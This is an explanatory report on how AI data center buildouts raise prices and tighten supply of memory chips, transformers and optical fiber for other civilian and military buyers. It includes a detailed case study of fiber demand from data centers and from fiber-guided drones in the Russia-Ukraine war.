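# How AI data centers change the price and supply of components that others need

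## What data centers buy and how their orders reach other buyers

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Banks, governments and internet companies have run data centers for decades. The ones that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models are much larger and use far more electricity per square foot. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and a few other companies, known as hyperscalers, are building most of them. Their orders include memory chips, optical fiber, transformers, gas turbines and water. Phone makers, electric utilities, hospitals and armies want many of the same things. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where one group's purchases raise the price or use up the supply so that other buyers get less.

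Some of these shortages date back to 2021, before the AI boom. War, tariffs, low investment by suppliers and the renewal of old power grids have all contributed to them. Separating AI's share from the rest requires knowing what data center builders buy and how an order for one site can leave a utility or a drone maker elsewhere without parts.

### The parts and the bill

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt data center campus at about $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The computers and their network cost about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The campus draws about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. It holds about 1,170 racks of computers, each drawing around 142 kilowatts, compared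 with 5 to 10 for an older rack.

Other estimates vary, partly because of differences in hardware and in how people count gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power the campus draws, including cooling. The same campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt used by the computers alone. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion for an earlier generation of Nvidia hardware. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects up to $47 billion for the next generation.

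Bernstein's breakdown also serves as a rough parts list. The table gives its shares for the main items only. The memory share overlaps with the processor share because some memory comes attached to the processors.

| Part | Share of cost | Other civilian buyers | Military buyers or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors (GPUs) | 39% | Research laboratories, smaller cloud companies | Military computing centers |
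| Memory chips | 3–4% | Makers of phones, PCs, cars and medical devices | Aerospace and defense electronics |
| Network equipment and cabling, including optical fiber | 13% | Telephone and internet companies | Communications, fiber-guided drones |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | Power companies, hospitals | Bases, warships |
| Transformers | 5% | Electric utilities, factories | Bases, weapons factories |
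| Backup power supplies (UPS) | 4% | Hospitals, factories | Bases |
| Cooling equipment | 4% | Food storage, offices, chip factories | Bases, ships |

The table excludes water and grid electricity because they are running costs. Purchases also vary by site. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that the site takes all its power from the grid, so the model includes substations but no turbines. A builder who cannot get a grid connection in time also buys turbines.

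A dual-use component is a part or material that both civilian and military buyers need. In export-control law, governments also use the term for goods on a list, but an army can run short of a part that isn't on any list. Memory is one example. On the investor call transcribed in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), the American chipmaker Micron said its factory in Manassas, Virginia, had started producing an older type of DRAM, the working memory of a computer, for customers in the car, industrial, medical, aerospace and defense markets.

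Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. For the United States alone, he estimates that builders will complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts afterwards. The pipeline implies about $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. According to his March draft, railroad building averaged about 2.4% of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890. The projections are based on a list of projects, some of which may never go ahead.

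A more recent count leaves Oracle out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the other four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected $720–740 billion for the full year.

However, dollar totals are a poor guide to quantities. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. Shortages also cause some of the growth. According to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*, Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion citing memory costs, so the extra $20 billion is not evidence of more chips. Estimates also disagree on how much of the money reaches industrial suppliers. A third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus goes to the building and power, while RSM's *No end in sight* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of data center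 spending goes to industrial infrastructure.

### Four routes from an order to a shortage

Data center orders reach other buyers most simply when both buy the same finished product. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a special memory made of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor, but the server around them also holds ordinary DRAM, the same kind used in office servers. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI* gives the amounts as 1.6 terabytes of HBM and roughly 3 terabytes of ordinary memory for a server with eight processors. A typical non-AI server from 2025 has less than 1 terabyte in all. Each such AI server therefore takes at least three ordinary servers' worth of memory from the common supply, not counting the HBM.

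Buyers of different products can also compete when their suppliers depend on the same upstream input. Manufacturers draw optical fiber from a glass rod called a preform, and a preform used for data center cable cannot also supply the thin fiber that a fiber-guided drone unwinds behind it in flight to receive commands that radio jamming cannot block. Chips of nearly every kind start as silicon wafers, and transformers for data centers and for towns both have cores of electrical steel. The blades in the hottest part of a power-station turbine and of a jet engine are precision castings that the same foundries can make, so an order for a data center's power plant could in principle delay an aircraft engine. This kind of competition is hard to trace because the drone maker, for example, sees only that its fiber supplier is late.

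Data centers can reduce supply even for buyers who use none of the same products or materials, if a factory's owner moves capacity to a more profitable product. HBM and standard DRAM come off the same production lines, and S&P Global (2026) attributed the tightening supply of standard DRAM to the shift toward HBM. Micron said on its call that each new generation of HBM has a higher "trade ratio", meaning that the factory gives up more standard DRAM for every unit of HBM. It also said that memory makers have converted clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips, from NAND to DRAM. NAND is the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, so a company that buys only storage chips can lose supply because demand for DRAM has grown.

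The last route is reservation. A long-term agreement is a contract that reserves a supplier's output for a buyer over several quarters or years, often with price limits. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16, covering roughly 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume. They typically last five years, from 2026 to 2030, but those with automotive customers generally last three. All 16 are "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the customer to pay for the agreed volume whether or not it still wants it. The largest set a maximum price at the spring 2026 market level and a minimum price that would still give Micron better margins than at the peak of any past cycle. Customers back the agreements with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Micron will return the cash toward the end of the term, but a customer that abandons its agreement forfeits it (Fortune,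 2026).

Such contracts do not always favor AI companies. Nine of the 16 customers are smaller automotive suppliers, who now have a claim on chips that a hyperscaler might otherwise have bought. Buyers without a contract lose out, and the market-research firm IDC (2026) sees a widening gap between buyers who have locked in memory supply and those who have not. Other commitments are larger. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, after signing multiyear agreements for technical infrastructure, inventory and energy.

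Reserving supply also creates two prices. Regular customers negotiate a contract price in advance, while anyone who needs goods at once pays the spot price. When the news reports a soaring spot price, only a small part of the market may be paying it.

### How far the price rises

The size of a price rise depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by one percent. Suppose new demand appears, equal to some percentage of the market. The price must rise until suppliers make enough more, and other buyers make do with enough less, to free up that amount. As an approximation, with both elasticities written as positive numbers:

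*price rise (%) ≈ demand shift (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

*Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) applied this to a case that somewhat resembles AI. A United States mandate had made ethanol producers a large new buyer of grain, taking about 5% of the world's calories from corn, wheat, rice and soybeans. The paper estimated a supply elasticity of 0.11 and a demand elasticity of 0.05. Dividing 5% by the sum of the two, 0.16, gives a price increase of about 31%, close to the paper's own estimate of roughly 30%. About two thirds of the diverted grain came from extra production and one third from people consuming less.

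A new buyer can raise prices a great deal and still account for the smaller part of an increase. Corn prices nearly quadrupled between 2006 and 2008, but Roberts and Schlenker (2010) concluded in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* that other factors probably played a larger role than ethanol. Their estimate of ethanol's effect on prices also fell to 20% if a third of the grain's calories were recovered as animal feed.

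To apply the same arithmetic to a component, suppose its factories are full, so output is fixed and the supply elasticity is zero. If data centers take an extra 10% of output and the other buyers' demand elasticity is 0.4, the price rises by about 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25%.

If contracts lock up half of the output and their holders give up nothing, the extra 10 units in every 100 must come out of the 50 left on the open market. Buyers there must cut their purchases by 20%, and the price they pay rises by about 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. That is twice the rise without the contracts, even though data centers want no more than before.

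The approximation is good only for small changes. If the demand elasticity stayed at 0.4 throughout, the exact price increases would be about 30% and 75%. Prices rise less when supply can grow: with a supply elasticity of 0.6, the increase in the first case is 10% instead of 25%. The same demand can therefore raise prices sharply for two years and much less once new factories open.

Most components have no good elasticity estimates to put into the formula. Roberts and Schlenker could use bad harvests, which cut supply for reasons unrelated to demand, but transformers have no equivalent source of supply shocks. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls the elasticity of memory "always a hot debate". Uncertainty about elasticity also raises the expected price increase. If the demand elasticity in the example were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the price would rise by 50% or 17%, an average of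 33%, compared with 25% at the middle value of 0.4. When Berry and colleagues made the same correction to their food estimate, it went up.

When transformers are scarce, data centers can outbid some utilities. Transformers make up about 5% of a data center's cost, so a doubling of their price adds about 5% to the bill. A delay is worse. If servers last six years, as Google assumes, the $5.6 billion of computers in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus lose about $2.6 million of value a day, whether or not they have power. A builder who already has the computers will therefore pay a very high price for a transformer. A utility that spends much of its budget on transformers can't afford to do the same, and will put off replacing old ones.

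### When the price does not move

Price often does not decide who gets the goods. Carlton (1991), in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, pointed out that most manufacturers must set a price before they know how strong demand will be. If they set it too low, they get more orders than they can fill. But they do know their customers. In Carlton's simplest example, a factory with two identical customers can give each of them half its output, which is efficient even if the owner has no idea what price would have balanced supply and demand. So in a boom, sellers may refuse new customers and put established ones on quotas. Carlton also noted that the price of goods such as steel, paper and chemicals often stays the same for a given buyer for a year or two, or longer.

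Shortages lead partly to longer waits instead of higher prices. *Equilibrium Fluctuations When Price and Delivery Lag Clear the Market* (Carlton, 1983) treats the delivery date as part of the product, so price and lead time (the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods) adjust together. A transformer that sells at last year's price but takes much longer to arrive is a worse deal, although a price index would show no change. RSM puts current lead times for power transformers and switchgear at three to five years. Contract prices can also mislead. In another model, Carlton showed that they can move by different amounts from short-term prices, and even in the opposite direction.

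Suppliers that demand prepayment effectively raise the price, because the buyer loses the use of the money. They also shut out buyers who lack the cash. Cancelled orders are worse for buyers. If the contract allows, a supplier can gain by cancelling an order it accepted at an old price and selling to someone who will pay more. Buyers may also cancel their own products. Hewlett Packard and Dell have warned that they may drop some laptop models because memory is too expensive or because they may not get enough of it, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. Micron estimates that memory per server is growing a little more slowly because its customers are spreading a tight allocation over as many machines as they can.

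Hyperscalers also face supply delays. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected spending for the year by $5 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Someone who saw only the spending figures could have mistaken that shortage for a fall in demand.

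## Three explanations of the shortages

People disagree about how scarce memory, fiber and electrical equipment would be without data centers. Some say AI companies are outbidding everyone else for a supply that can't grow quickly. Others say AI demand arrived late and added to shortages that war, tariffs and years of low investment had already made likely. Optimists say AI companies are paying for factories and technologies that everyone will use later. A government that blames AI might reserve chips for other buyers, while one that expects AI companies to pay for new factories might prefer to wait.

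### AI outbids everyone else

Tews (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* that the memory shortage is a matter of who can pay. AI companies have more money than carmakers, appliance makers, medical device makers or defense contractors, so scarce memory goes to them. High prices would normally attract new supply, but three companies make over 95% of the world's DRAM, and a new factory takes three to five years to go from planning to production. Tews therefore expects no market correction soon and wants a formal government inquiry into the shortage's effect on American manufacturers.

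*The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes who gains and who loses from the shortage. Chipmakers and their shareholders gain. Hyperscalers pay more but get priority and can lock in future supply. Makers of phones, laptops and telecom equipment pay more and get less. Carmakers also can't easily switch suppliers, because they need a long time to approve a new supplier's part. Universities, smaller companies and governments may also find it harder to get computing power.

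IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) goes further and calls the shift of wafers to HBM a "zero-sum game" between AI processors and consumer devices. IDC sees a possibly permanent reallocation of the world's wafer capacity rather than another boom-and-bust cycle in the memory industry. It expects makers of cheap phones to suffer most because their margins are thin, and memory makes up 15–20% of the cost of parts even in a mid-range phone. Apple and Samsung, by contrast, can secure memory 12 to 24 months in advance.

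On this account, people who never use AI help pay for it, as the Bloomberg columnist Lee complains in *The AI Memory Crunch Is Coming for Your Wallet* (2026). The market-research firm Gartner has warned that PCs costing less than $500 could disappear by 2028, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *You're Worried About the Wrong Chips* (2026).

On June 3, 2026, the cable industry's association, NCTA (2026), and eight other trade groups wrote to the Trump administration's Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The signatories represent carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and rural broadband companies, among others. They warned of higher prices for electronics and internet infrastructure, risks to the production of cars and medical devices, and federal contractors, especially small ones, failing to deliver on their contracts. They asked the government to support more memory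 factories in the United States and allied countries, ensure that capacity serves every part of the market, and speed up approval for regulated products that manufacturers have to redesign around a different chip. The groups praised AI's promise and did not ask for limits on data centers. In *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), Senator Bernie Moreno's office makes a more drastic proposal, that the United States restrict memory exports until its own carmakers have enough.

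CSIS reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose government action on prices or production, arguing that it could distort the market and make the shortage worse.

If AI buyers are outbidding everyone else, shortages should follow AI orders closely and spread to any product that competes with AI parts for factory space. They should ease quickly if hyperscalers cut their spending, but could otherwise last a long time. J.P. Morgan says the DRAM shortage may take years to unwind, and SK Hynix's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply in 2030 even with new factories. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* gives a milder version of this explanation, attributing the shortages to both rising demand and constrained supply, and cites industry forecasts that they will last through at least 2027.

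### AI is one cause among several

Transformers became scarce early. In *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, Chopra and Boucher, analysts at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported that the average wait had grown from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. They do not mention data centers in their explanation.

Many American transformers have passed their design life of 35 to 40 years, and utilities are replacing them. During the pandemic, manufacturers expected demand for transformers to fall, and production of electrical steel and copper slowed. Demand then rose instead, and steel prices doubled. Transformers also need custom parts that only specialist manufacturers can supply. It can take decades for a transformer maker to break even on its investment, and the existing makers had full order books and rising margins, so they had little reason to risk expanding. *Addressing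 the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, also attributes the long waits to supply chain disruptions in the pandemic.

Flat demand for electricity may have made suppliers more cautious. Wood Mackenzie figures reported by pv magazine show that American consumption fell by 1% between 2010 and 2020 and then rose by 7%. A manufacturer planning in 2019 would have seen little reason to keep spare capacity. Much of the later demand had nothing to do with AI. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, demand since 2019 has grown most for the transformers that raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage, because each new wind or solar farm needs one. Electric cars, heat pumps and new factories added to demand for other types. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers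 will face supply deficits* lists scarce steel, a shortage of factory workers and tariffs among the pressures on supply and cost in 2025.

War is the main rival explanation for the shortage of optical fiber. The American Ceramic Society attributes the recent surge in prices mainly to demand for fiber-guided drones, which first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, during Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region. These drones commonly carry 5 to 20 kilometers of fiber, which often stays on the battlefield. An army that flies them every day therefore has to keep buying fiber, while a data center's cable lasts for years. Data centers accounted for less than 5% of world fiber demand in 2024, although the Society expects them to reach about 30% by 2027.

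In memory, the argument begins with the slump of 2022 and 2023, when prices collapsed and manufacturers cut output and investment just before AI orders arrived. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that global memory sales rose by nearly 79% in 2024 to $165 billion, which implies only about $92 billion in 2023. On this reading, some of the later boom was a recovery, and another glut will eventually follow.

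Wood Mackenzie has since given data centers a much bigger role. Boucher, who co-wrote the early transformer analysis, told Channel Dive that the constraints were now "predominantly driven by data centers". The firm estimates that data centers made up under 2% of the American market for electrical equipment six years earlier and could make up 40% by 2030. Both analyses could be right if other causes started the shortage and AI is prolonging it.

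If the shortages have separate causes, they should end at different times. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for transformers, reported in EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, fits this. In the forecast, the shortfall in large power transformers shrinks from 30% in 2025 to 5% by 2030, and the shortfall in power-plant transformers shrinks from 47% to 14%. The pole-mounted transformers that serve ordinary streets go into surplus. But the shortage of three-phase, ground-level units gets worse, because data centers, vehicle chargers and factories all use them. By the same logic, fiber prices should depend on the war in Ukraine as well as on AI spending.

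### AI pays for capacity that others will use

Josh Zoffer, a former Biden White House economic official who now invests in AI, made the optimistic case in a July 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Data centres are a crucial test of US industrial resolve*. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) takes up Zoffer's phrase and argues that a country usually has to make sacrifices now to have strategic capacity later.

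Quaglione cites two American failures. In 1977 President Carter warned that a secure energy supply would mean higher costs for a time. Later presidents instead tried to talk prices down and drew on reserves, which delayed the necessary investment. The rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, had drastically cut its operations by 2000, and American industry came to rely on cheaper Chinese producers. In both cases the cost of building was obvious, but the consequences of not building appeared only later. Quaglione sees the same mistake in the cancellation of at least $85 billion of data center projects over three years and in the moratorium that New York enacted in July 2026. By this logic, a few years of expensive chips and transformers could be worth accepting.

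*Thank God For Data Centers*, an essay by Packy McCormick in his newsletter *Not Boring*, explains how one buyer's spending could lower prices for others. Many new technologies are expensive until manufacturers have made a lot of them, and few customers will pay for the early units. Data center builders will pay, for the same reasons they can outbid utilities for transformers. McCormick compares the builders to the Apollo program. Fairchild Semiconductor first sold integrated circuits at $120 each in 1961, when almost nobody outside the military and the space program needed them. By 1963 the laboratory designing Apollo's guidance computer was using 60% of American output. Prices later fell to $2 and then $1, and commercial buyers became the main customers.

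McCormick thinks data centers could do the same for new kinds of transformers, geothermal power and nuclear reactors, and that the benefit would survive an AI crash. Once manufacturers have learned to make a reactor cheaply, they don't forget because the first customer has gone bankrupt. (They might, of course, go bankrupt too.)

The simplest version of the argument relies only on more factories, not on new technology. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* anticipates that the three largest memory makers may increase their capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, though it expects little relief from the shortage in the next year or two.

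Electricity works differently, because a new customer can help pay for equipment that already exists. Suppose a network has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center adds 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours and needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents for everyone. If it needs $500 million a year of new equipment and everyone shares the bill, the average rises to 12 cents. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026), at Columbia University, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis that found a pattern similar to the first case. In the states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2025, average prices generally fell by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation. The Center adds that the outcome depends on how regulators allocate costs and on whether there is enough supply. In a report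 on the same Columbia project, which Google supported, Axios notes that demand is putting increasing pressure on prices.

Some supporters therefore want governments to set conditions. Jake Higdon, in ProMarket, argues that policymakers should require hyperscalers to contribute to shared industrial infrastructure rather than compete with other industries for it. States would designate industrial zones where a data center's demand for power helps attract factories. Quaglione suggests giving builders loans, tax breaks or faster permits if they invest in the grid or share excess profits.

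All of these versions predict a temporary shortage, followed by lower prices than other buyers would have paid without AI. They differ on where the new capacity has to be. A phone maker benefits from a Korean memory factory as much as from one in Idaho. Zoffer and Quaglione care about American industrial strength, so the location matters to them. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* cites a World Trade Organization estimate that imports account for 70–90% of the value of US AI investment.

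### Where the explanations part

People disagree about how much of a price rise is due to AI partly because they mean different things by "due to". In the earlier example, data centers want an extra 10% of a component's output. Prices rise by 25% if factories are full, and by 10% if suppliers can expand with an elasticity of 0.6. Suppose the factories are full only because their owners were too cautious to build. Without AI, the price would not have risen at all, so AI explains all 25 points. Without the caution, it would have risen by 10%, so the caution explains 15 points. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to more than the total rise.

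Measuring AI's effect requires estimating how much prices would have risen without AI orders. Shortages that began before AI orders were large, or that are just as bad in products unrelated to AI, would suggest that AI is one cause among several. Price jumps soon after hyperscalers place orders would suggest crowding out. Fiber may provide a natural test. If the fighting in Ukraine stopped and fiber stayed expensive, drones would seem less important. If the price instead fell sharply while data centers kept buying, that would support the American Ceramic Society's claim. Comparing products is difficult, though, because factories can switch between them. The Society reports that some manufacturers have moved from standard telecom fiber to a type that both data centers and drones use, so demand from either could be causing a telephone company's shortage.

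A large cut in AI spending would be the most informative event for judging how long the shortages will last. If AI is the main cause, prices should drop quickly. If old grids, tariffs or a lack of skilled workers matter more, prices and waiting times would stay high. Falling prices while AI orders were still growing would be good evidence that the orders had paid for enough new capacity to serve other buyers. Cheap memory after an AI crash would be weaker evidence, because memory has had gluts before, but it would count for more if manufacturers could keep selling at the low price without losing money and cutting output again. If other buyers still paid more after the new factories had opened, that would support IDC's idea of a permanent reallocation.

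The cost may also fall on different people at different times. If data centers are crowding out other buyers, those with thin margins or no contracts should lose most, and a widening gap between what hyperscalers and small manufacturers pay for the same chip would be evidence of this. If general supply problems are to blame, hyperscalers should face similar waits and price increases, allowing for the size of their orders. The optimistic view depends partly on what the new factories make, since standard DRAM and ordinary transformers would help other buyers much more than HBM would. It also depends on who pays for new capacity, which for the grid means whether data centers' bills cover the lines and substations that utilities build for them. Even if the optimists are right about prices in 2030, that would not help a small contractor that goes out of business in 2026 because it cannot get memory.

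## Optical fiber: how far data centers drove up the price

Standard optical fiber in China cost about five times as much in mid-2026 as at the start of 2025. The American Ceramic Society attributes the increase mainly to drones. But at a conference in October 2026, Wen Ku, who heads the China Communications Standards Association, attributed it to the AI computing boom and the limited supply of preforms, according to *AI算力驱动光通信迭代，算力需求将迎十万倍量级提升* (周, 2026). Adding up how much fiber each group of buyers used can settle part of this disagreement, although the wartime figures are poor.

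### One glass rod, two grades

A manufacturer makes a preform, the glass rod from which fiber is drawn, by depositing very pure glass from vapor, layer by layer, with a little germanium in the center to keep light inside the core. A draw tower then softens the tip of the rod, pulls it into a thread about an eighth of a millimeter thick and coats the thread in plastic. The preform accounts for most of the cost of the fiber, and a new preform plant usually takes more than two years to reach useful output, according to *算力成光纤行业第一增长引擎* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 广州日报. China appears to have plenty of nominal preform capacity, but some of it is mothballed and takes months to restart, as the analyst Ali explains in *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens*. Companies that draw fiber but buy their preforms from others have had trouble getting them.

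Buyers choose among grades of fiber set by the International Telecommunication Union. Telephone and internet companies use the standard grade, G.652.D, for long-distance lines, city networks and many home connections. It leaks light if it bends to a radius much below 30 millimeters. G.657.A2 tolerates bends down to 7.5 millimeters, so it suits the crowded cable trays of a data center, the corners of an apartment and the tightly wound spool on a drone. G.657.A2 also meets the standard for G.652.D, so a telephone company can use it in place of ordinary fiber, but a drone maker can't safely use ordinary fiber in place of G.657.A2.

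Manufacturers have been switching to A2 fiber, to the detriment of telephone companies. Patidar, an analyst at the British commodity research firm CRU, explains in *CRU introduces monthly optical fibre price reporting in response to market volatility* that Chinese producers switched because A2 earned higher margins.

Preforms also became more expensive, but by less than fiber. GMT8 Press' *Some types of light sticks have increased in price* (2026), which mistranslates "preforms" as "light sticks", reports that the preform for a kilometer of A2 went from 22–30 yuan in early 2025 to 160 yuan in June 2026. The finished fiber rose from about 32 yuan to 240 or more. The gap between the two prices grew from 10 yuan at most to about 80, so companies with both preforms and draw towers gained at both stages.

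### What a kilometer costs

CRU's global index tracks spot prices of G.652.D fiber in China, India, Europe and the United States. The index fell for 32 months in a row to a record low of 78.6 in March 2025. It recovered only to 88.7 by November, then reached 107.9 in January 2026 and 263.0 in March, the sharpest rise since the series began in 2017.

Most of the other published prices come from people who buy or sell fiber. Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China* and Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* report prices for standard fiber in China that the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti obtained. A second Militarnyi article, *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, gives the prices drone makers paid. The cable manufacturer Hengtong published spot quotations in *Optical Fiber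 Shortage 2026* (2026), and 中财网's *AI光器件供不应求 长周期涨价支撑光纤龙头* (2026) gives a quarterly average. For A2 fiber, 陈 (2026), *国产光纤全球“爆单”*, gives Chinese figures, and a DroneXL article (2026) gives Western quotations.

| Product and market | Date | Price per km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (G.652.D), China | January 2025 | 16 yuan ($2.33) | Kyiv Post |
| Standard, China | January 2026 | 40 yuan ($5.83) | Kyiv Post |
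| Standard, China, before tax | May 2026 | about 120 yuan | Hengtong |
| Standard, China, average | July–September 2026 | 105 yuan | 中财网 |
| Bend-resistant (G.657.A2), China | 2025 | 32 yuan | 陈 |
| Bend-resistant, China | April 2026 | 240 yuan | 陈 |
| Bend-resistant, China, before tax | May 2026 | about 260 yuan | Hengtong |
| Bend-resistant, Western suppliers | March 2026 | $33–35 | DroneXL |
| Fiber for drones, Ukraine | Before the 2026 rise | $4–5 | Militarnyi |
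| Fiber for drones, Ukraine | Early 2026 | $20, sometimes $30 | Militarnyi |

Much of the disagreement between reported prices disappears when they are compared for the same grade of fiber and the same date. At the exchange rate Kyiv Post used, 32 yuan is about $4.70, which fits the $4–5 that drone makers used to pay. The later price of 240 yuan is about $35, which matches the Western quotations. The often-quoted rise from 16 to 40 yuan covers standard fiber and ends in January 2026, just before the biggest jump.

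Other differences come from what the price includes. According to its August methodology guide (CRU 2026), CRU's prices are for bare fiber at the factory gate, in orders of at least 5,000 km, and include value-added tax only in China. Hengtong's 120 yuan would be about 136 with China's 13% tax. Drone units buy fiber wound on spools. *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (404 Media) quotes the Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko as saying that a 50 km spool had gone from $300 to $2,500, or from $6 to $50 per km. DroneXL calculates that bare fiber would account for $1,750 of the new price, and the rest would go to spooling, packaging, transport and a wartime markup.

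Large customers paid less than the spot price. In September 2026 China Mobile agreed to pay an average of 102.56 yuan per km of fiber in ordinary cable, about 90% more than in its previous purchase, according to 中财网's *移动普缆二采价涨九成 光纤行业景气周期开启* (2026). Bare fiber alone cost about as much on the spot market, where its price had more than quadrupled in a year. Even so, China Mobile had to raise its maximum price after its first round of bidding failed.

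CRU's price series is the best independent check, but it doesn't cover every sale. CRU collects prices from buyers and sellers by phone, email and message, prefers completed deals to opinions, and tries to confirm each deal with both sides. It sets no minimum number of responses, and its staff use their judgment when little fiber is sold. That judgment probably mattered more than usual in early 2026, when many factories were selling mainly to regular customers.

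### Why Chinese prices spread

Kyiv Post puts China's share of world output at roughly 60%, and a People's Daily article summarized by Chinascope (2026) puts its share of capacity at about 70%. 广州日报 cites an industry report that gives Chinese companies just over 45% of the world market. These figures measure different things, but all of them are large enough that a shortage in China quickly spreads to other countries.

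Patidar found fairly weak demand in Europe, yet prices rose there because Europe imports much of its fiber from Asia. By January 2026 Chinese prices had passed European ones for the first time in more than seven years. In the first seven months of 2026, Chinese exports of fiber and cable rose by 351% in value and 204% in average price, according to 广州日报, so the quantity rose by nearly half.

Russia depends on China for fiber more than most countries do. Its only fiber factory, in Saransk, could make about 4 million km a year, less than 1% of world consumption, until Ukrainian drones struck it in April and May 2025 and halted production. The loss hardly affected global supply, but Russia then had to import all its fiber, and sanctions closed off American and Japanese suppliers. In early 2026 Chinese suppliers raised prices for Russian customers to between 2.5 and 4 times the earlier level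 and began asking for full payment in advance. Reopening the factory wouldn't do much to relieve the shortage, because it used imported preforms.

### Adding up the demand

Chinese analysts cited by Vedomosti estimated that Russia used nearly 60 million km of fiber in 2025, about 10.5% of world output, up from a previous high of no more than 1%. Those figures imply world output of about 570 million km. According to 陈, CRU estimated data center demand at 69.6 million km in 2025. The American Ceramic Society, also citing CRU, reports that this demand grew roughly 76% that year, which implies about 40 million km in 2024.

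| Buyer | Use in 2025 (million km) | Share of world use | Increase on 2024 (million km) | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 70 | 12% | 30 | Mostly bend-resistant indoors, several types between sites |
| Russia | Nearly 60 | 10.5% | At least 54 | A2 for drones, standard for telecom |
| Everyone else, including Ukraine | About 440 | 77% | Unknown | Mostly standard, A2 for some home connections and Ukraine's drones |

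These figures don't fit the Society's statement that data centers took less than 5% of world demand in 2024, since 40 million km would be about 7% of a market this size. 陈 uses the 5% figure for AI-driven demand only, which may explain the difference.

The table seems to support the Society's view that drones were the main cause in 2025. Russia and data centers together used 84 million km more fiber than in 2024, and Russia accounted for almost two thirds of that increase. But 陈 reports that CRU expects data centers to use more than 100 million km in 2026, and 中财网 cites a forecast of 69% growth, which would bring their use to about 118 million km. If Russia's use stayed at its 2025 level, data centers would account for 53–59% of the combined increase from 2024 to 2026.

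The Russian number is also the least reliable in the table. Militarnyi, Kyiv Post and several other outlets repeat the same Vedomosti report, so they don't confirm one another. Ukrainian media have a reason to stress how much fiber Russia's army takes, and the Russian cable makers Vedomosti interviewed have a reason to blame someone else for their price increases. Chinese exports of fiber-optic cable to Russia peaked at 717,500 km in November 2025, according to 404 Media, whereas 60 million km a year would require an average of 5 million km a month.

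The gap could exist because the export figure counts kilometers of cable, each containing many fibers, or because Russia bought fiber through other countries. The 60 million figure may also be too high. If a drone carries 10 to 20 km of fiber, 55 million km would be enough for roughly 3 to 5.5 million drones a year, or 7,500 to 15,000 a day. Kyiv Post describes Russian demand as tens of thousands of drones, without giving a period. Even 90,000 drones a month, with 20 km each, would use only about 22 million km a year.

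Ukraine's share is even harder to estimate. Kyiv Post estimates that Russia and Ukraine together "probably consume" 50–60 million km a year, which leaves little or nothing for Ukraine if Russia used nearly 60 million. Ukraine makes no optical fiber and buys much of it through middlemen in the Gulf states, so its trade records would miss a lot.

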